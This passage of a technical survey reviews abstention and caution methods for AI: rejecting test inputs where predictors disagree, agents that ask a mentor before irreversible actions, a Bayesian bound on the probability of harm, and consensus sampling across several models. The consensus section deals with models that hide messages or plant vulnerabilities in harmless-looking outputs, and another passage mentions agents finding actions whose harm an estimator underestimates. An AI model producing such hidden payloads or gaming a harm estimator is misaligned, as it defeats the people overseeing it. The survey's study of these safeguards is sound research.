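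3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree and search again. Otherwise stop.

When the search stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε* of the test inputs in S. Otherwise the true rule, which agrees with h on the training inputs, would be a predictor of the kind sought in step 2. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε* of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε* rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training input and so, by a capacity argument, rarely rejects fresh inputs from P.

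The algorithm needs the unlabelled test inputs because an adversary who finds one confident mistake can submit it repeatedly, and a threshold fixed in advance will accept it every time. In the test set, the copies form a large group on which another predictor disagrees with h, so the algorithm rejects them. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) describes this abstention guarantee as the first for arbitrary classes of bounded VC dimension.

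The guarantee needs on the order of d/ε² examples, compared with d/ε in ordinary realizable learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the d/ε² requirement cannot be improved in general. The guarantee also requires the labelling rule to stay the same between training and testing. If the best predictor in the class is wrong on a fraction η of inputs, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η, or about 10 percent for η = 0.01.

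For deep networks, d usually exceeds n, so the bound is vacuous. The algorithm would also behave badly, because step 2 could find a network that matches h on the training inputs and contradicts it on almost every test input. However, in small experiments on handwritten letters, a simplified version of the method achieved high accuracy. It rejected mostly capital letters, which were absent from training, or misclassified letters that an adversary had repeated.

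### Asking a mentor

Some mistakes are irreversible, so an agent can't learn to avoid them by trial and error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the agent a mentor who, when asked, shows what to do in the current situation. The agent never observes the probability of catastrophe. The aim is for its total risk to approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

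In general, an agent that rarely asks a mentor for help cannot be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and in each section one of two actions is perfectly safe. Each use of the other action risks catastrophe, with a probability that rises from zero at the section's edges to 0.00005 in the middle. An agent that takes a million steps and asks for help 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It chooses the wrong action in about half of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor always chooses the safe action.

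The positive theorem assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. It also assumes local generalization, which means that copying an action the mentor demonstrated in a situation at distance r from the current one adds at most Lr to the risk, for some constant L. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help when no nearby demonstration supports the action it is about to take. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and asking for help in these cases limits the harm from each one.

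*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards in an environment where some moves cannot be undone. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help again approaches zero. Over T steps, both this share and the added risk of catastrophe shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of values that describe a situation. The decrease is much slower when n is large. For a million steps, the factor is 0.03 when n = 1 but 0.53 when n = 10. When n = 100, reducing it to 0.1 takes 10^202 steps.

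To use the method with a deep network, a developer needs a reliable mentor and a measure of distance that reflects risk. The agent doesn't have to know L or the underlying description of situations, but it must be able to compute the distance to the nearest relevant demonstration. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, acknowledges that computing these distances perfectly is unrealistic. It also describes a theorem for an agent that has no mentor and instead falls back on a policy known to be safe. That theorem assumes that situations are independent and that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar.

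### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose blocking an action if its probability of harm might be too high. Their system starts with a prior over a countable set of theories and updates it to a posterior as data arrive. Each theory assigns probabilities to observations and to harm from each action.

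Averaging over the posterior isn't cautious enough. If a theory with 1 percent of the posterior predicts certain harm and the others predict none, the average probability of harm is only 1 percent, even if that theory is true. A proposed alternative ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most the highest value that any kept theory gives, for every action at every time. The data don't have to be i.i.d.

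The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average as data arrive. The chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. If it never grows that much, the posterior stays above α and the rule keeps the true theory.

The key assumption is that the true theory has positive prior weight, and the rule becomes more cautious as this weight gets smaller. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and has prior weight 2^−100, then for δ = 0.01, α must be below 8 × 10^−33. A theory with a posterior of 10^−32 could then block an action.

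Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a game with ten actions, where a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. With small α, the rule blocked nearly everything, so explosions were rare and reward was low. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. With values in between, the rule performed much like the simple average.

Nobody can compute this posterior for theories rich enough to describe the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate it and to search for cautious theories, but the theorem doesn't cover errors in those estimates. One open problem they list is how to stop an agent from finding actions whose harm the estimator underestimates. The data must also record harm correctly. A theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when someone records harm make the same predictions until the recording fails.

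### Agreement among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that a developer has k models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. The danger they have in mind is an output that looks harmless, such as an image with a hidden message or a program with a planted vulnerability. Their algorithm makes up to R attempts to produce an answer:

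1. Pick a model at random and sample an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.

The algorithm abstains if it accepts no output in R attempts. On each attempt, the probability of returning a particular output is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it, which is no higher than the average over the safe models. Over R attempts, the probability of returning an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average for the s safest models. This bound holds for every set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to specify which outputs are unsafe.

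This limit doesn't ensure that the algorithm will return anything. That requires more than half of the models to be safe and the safe ones to overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same outputs. With three models, two of them safe and with an overlap of 0.2, the probability that the algorithm abstains after R attempts is at most 0.9^R. Bringing this bound below 1 percent takes 44 attempts, which raises the limit on the risk to 44 times that of the safe models.

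The method needs no retraining, and language models can supply the probabilities it requires. It suits short, constrained answers better than long texts, where the models' overlap may be tiny. Suppose two safe models each choose every token uniformly from ten options, nine of which they share. Their overlap on a text of 100 tokens is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. If the third model never produces the same texts as either of them, the method needs about 52,000 attempts to have an even chance of returning an answer.

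In an experiment with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. The algorithm never returned such an image, and by R = 4 it no longer abstained. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Kalai and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check.

### Where abstention fails

A confidence threshold doesn't catch confident mistakes, such as those models made on unfamiliar bacterial DNA in Ovadia and colleagues' tests. Detecting unfamiliar situations directly is also hard. Plaut describes an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent skilfully ran past it to the right-hand wall. Several sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. One of the two best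 rules asked with a fixed probability at every step. It worked because long attempts are usually failing, and Plaut notes that it would not help if reaching the wrong goal did immediate harm.

Most of these theorems also assume that abstaining is safe, which is false for a surgical robot in the middle of an operation. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a car that hands control to its driver, who may be asleep. Even a safe abstention has a downside. The figures for ResNet-50 imply that lowering the threshold from the 2 percent target to the 7 percent target makes the network answer another 35 percent of images and get about 14 percent of those wrong. Answering those images is better on average if an abstention is more than 14 percent as bad as a mistake. A learner may also abstain mostly on people who are rare in the training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their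 method in such cases.

For some tasks, abstaining seems to reduce helpfulness only slightly. Plaut reports an experiment in which 12 language models acted as agents in 144 simulated tasks. Telling them when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. But the experiment did not include a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused these changes.

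Users can also override an abstention. Someone who insists on the network's best guess for those additional images will get a wrong answer about 14 percent of the time, compared with 1.9 percent for the images it answered at the stricter threshold. With consensus sampling, a user can submit the prompt again. Ten submissions of R attempts each are equivalent to one submission with 10R attempts, so the limit on the risk is ten times as high.
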